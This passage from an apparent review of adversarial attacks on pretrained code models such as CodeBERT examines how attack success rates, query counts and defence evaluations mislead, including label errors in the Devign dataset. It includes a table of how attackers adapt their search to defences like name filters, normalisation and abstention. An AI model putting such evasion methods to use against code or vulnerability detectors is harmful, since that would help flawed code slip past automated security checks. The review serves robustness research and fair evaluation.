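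The literature is scattered. Of the 68 papers, 24 appeared at software engineering venues, 11 at AI venues and 10 at security venues, with the rest elsewhere or only as preprints. The fields use different vocabularies, which makes papers harder to find. Chen and colleagues, for example, derived their search terms from 14 papers at software engineering and security venues, and none at machine learning conferences. This is evidence that the split between fields distorts the counts. The split may also have discouraged work on guarantees, but that is a guess.

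A simpler explanation for the shortage of defences is that attacking is easier. Chen and colleagues suggest that it is often easier to discover a weakness than to prevent attacks, because researchers don't fully understand these models. An attack paper needs only some programs that fool a model, while a defence has to withstand attacks that nobody has tried. The count of forty papers on attacks and nine on defence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

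### Why published figures are hard to compare

Pan and colleagues name the lack of a common evaluation framework as one of the field's main problems. Even "success rate" has several meanings, apart from the question of which programs to count. For tasks such as summarisation, Chen and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the relative drop in BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference text, by the share of altered programs that compile. If BLEU falls from 20 to 8 and 90% of the programs compile, the success rate is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, which is not the percentage of outputs that are wrong.

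Query counts can also mislead, because the usual average includes only successful attacks. Suppose attack A fools a model on 20 easy programs, using 50 queries on each, and fails on the rest. Attack B does the same on those 20 and also succeeds on 40 harder programs, using 500 queries on each. B averages 350 queries, so A looks seven times as efficient, even though B used no more queries than A on the programs where both succeeded.

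Surveys can also introduce errors. In their survey, Chen and colleagues report an average success rate of 84.1% for GraphCodeAttack over three tasks and two models. The six results given earlier range from 5% to 84% and average about 58%. The survey's figure may come from a different version of the paper, but it matches the highest of the six.

Fair comparisons require running the attacks under the same conditions. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* did this for five attacks on three models. Chen and colleagues report that the more effective attacks generally needed more queries and produced less natural code, so a ranking by success rate alone favours attacks that make conspicuous changes. Public code makes such comparisons easier, and the review gives links to code for 40 of the 68 papers.

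### Attacks adapted to a defence

A defence looks better when the attack used to test it is weak. Chen and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows both the model and the defence. Many experiments test against a weaker attacker than this. Some only reuse programs that fooled the undefended model, while others run an existing search on the defended model without adapting it to the defence.

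Both shortcuts can hide serious weaknesses, as the fine-tuned model in *Vulnerable Code Search* and Wang's normalised LSTM showed.

An adapted attack includes the defence in its search:

| Defence | What the attacker searches for |
|---|---|
| Filter for strange names | harmful names that pass the filter |
| Normalisation | changes that remain after normalising |
| Abstention | wrong answers above the confidence threshold, or answers below it if the aim is to silence the model |
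| Vote over altered copies | changes that do harm on average over many copies |
| Reduced program graph | edits to parts that still have a path to the prediction |

Such tests can be slow. At EnBecome's speed on defect detection, an attack that needs 734 queries per program, the average for RNNS, would take about nine minutes per function, or six days for 1,000 functions. This may be one reason to test with a fixed set of adversarial programs, but those tests give little evidence of how well a model would resist an attacker willing to spend more time.

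### When the model is often wrong

Low accuracy can make a defect detector look more fragile than it is. In Han's experiments, attacks on undefended CodeBERT succeeded about twice as often for defects as for clones. But the defect detector had fewer correct predictions to lose, since it was only 61.86% accurate before the attacks, compared with 96.72% for the clone detector. If the success rates count only programs that the model first got right, the attacks turned similar shares of all predictions from right to wrong, 26% for defects and 21% for clones.

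A model that always gives the more common label is a useful baseline, because it is right at least half the time whatever the attacker does. Under attack, undefended CodeBERT does worse than this baseline, and CodeBERT with EnBecome does at most six percentage points better. Reporting only that the attack success rate fell from 42% to 10% would hide how little the defended model improves on the baseline.

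Wrong labels are another problem. Devign, the only defect dataset among the eight that Pan and colleagues list, contains functions from open-source C projects. According to Chen and colleagues, four security researchers labelled commits (sets of changes to a project) by whether they fixed a vulnerability. The dataset's makers then took the functions from those commits. If a fix changes five functions but the flaw was in only one, this method can label four harmless functions vulnerable. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable and could confirm only 68, which suggests that such errors are common in vulnerability data.

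Suppose a fifth of the labels for 1,000 functions are wrong, and a model is truly right about 700 of the functions. If its mistakes are unrelated to the labelling errors, the results look like this:

| | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Model truly right | 560, counted as right | 140, counted as wrong |
| Model truly wrong | 240, counted as wrong | 60, counted as right |

The measured accuracy is 62%, close to CodeBERT's, although the true accuracy is 70%. The attack targets the 620 answers counted as right, but 60 of these are mistakes. When the attack changes one of those 60, the model's answer becomes correct, yet the experiment counts the change as a successful attack. A defence that keeps the answer unchanged gets credit for preserving the mistake. The success rate excludes the 140 right answers with wrong labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker could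 change them.
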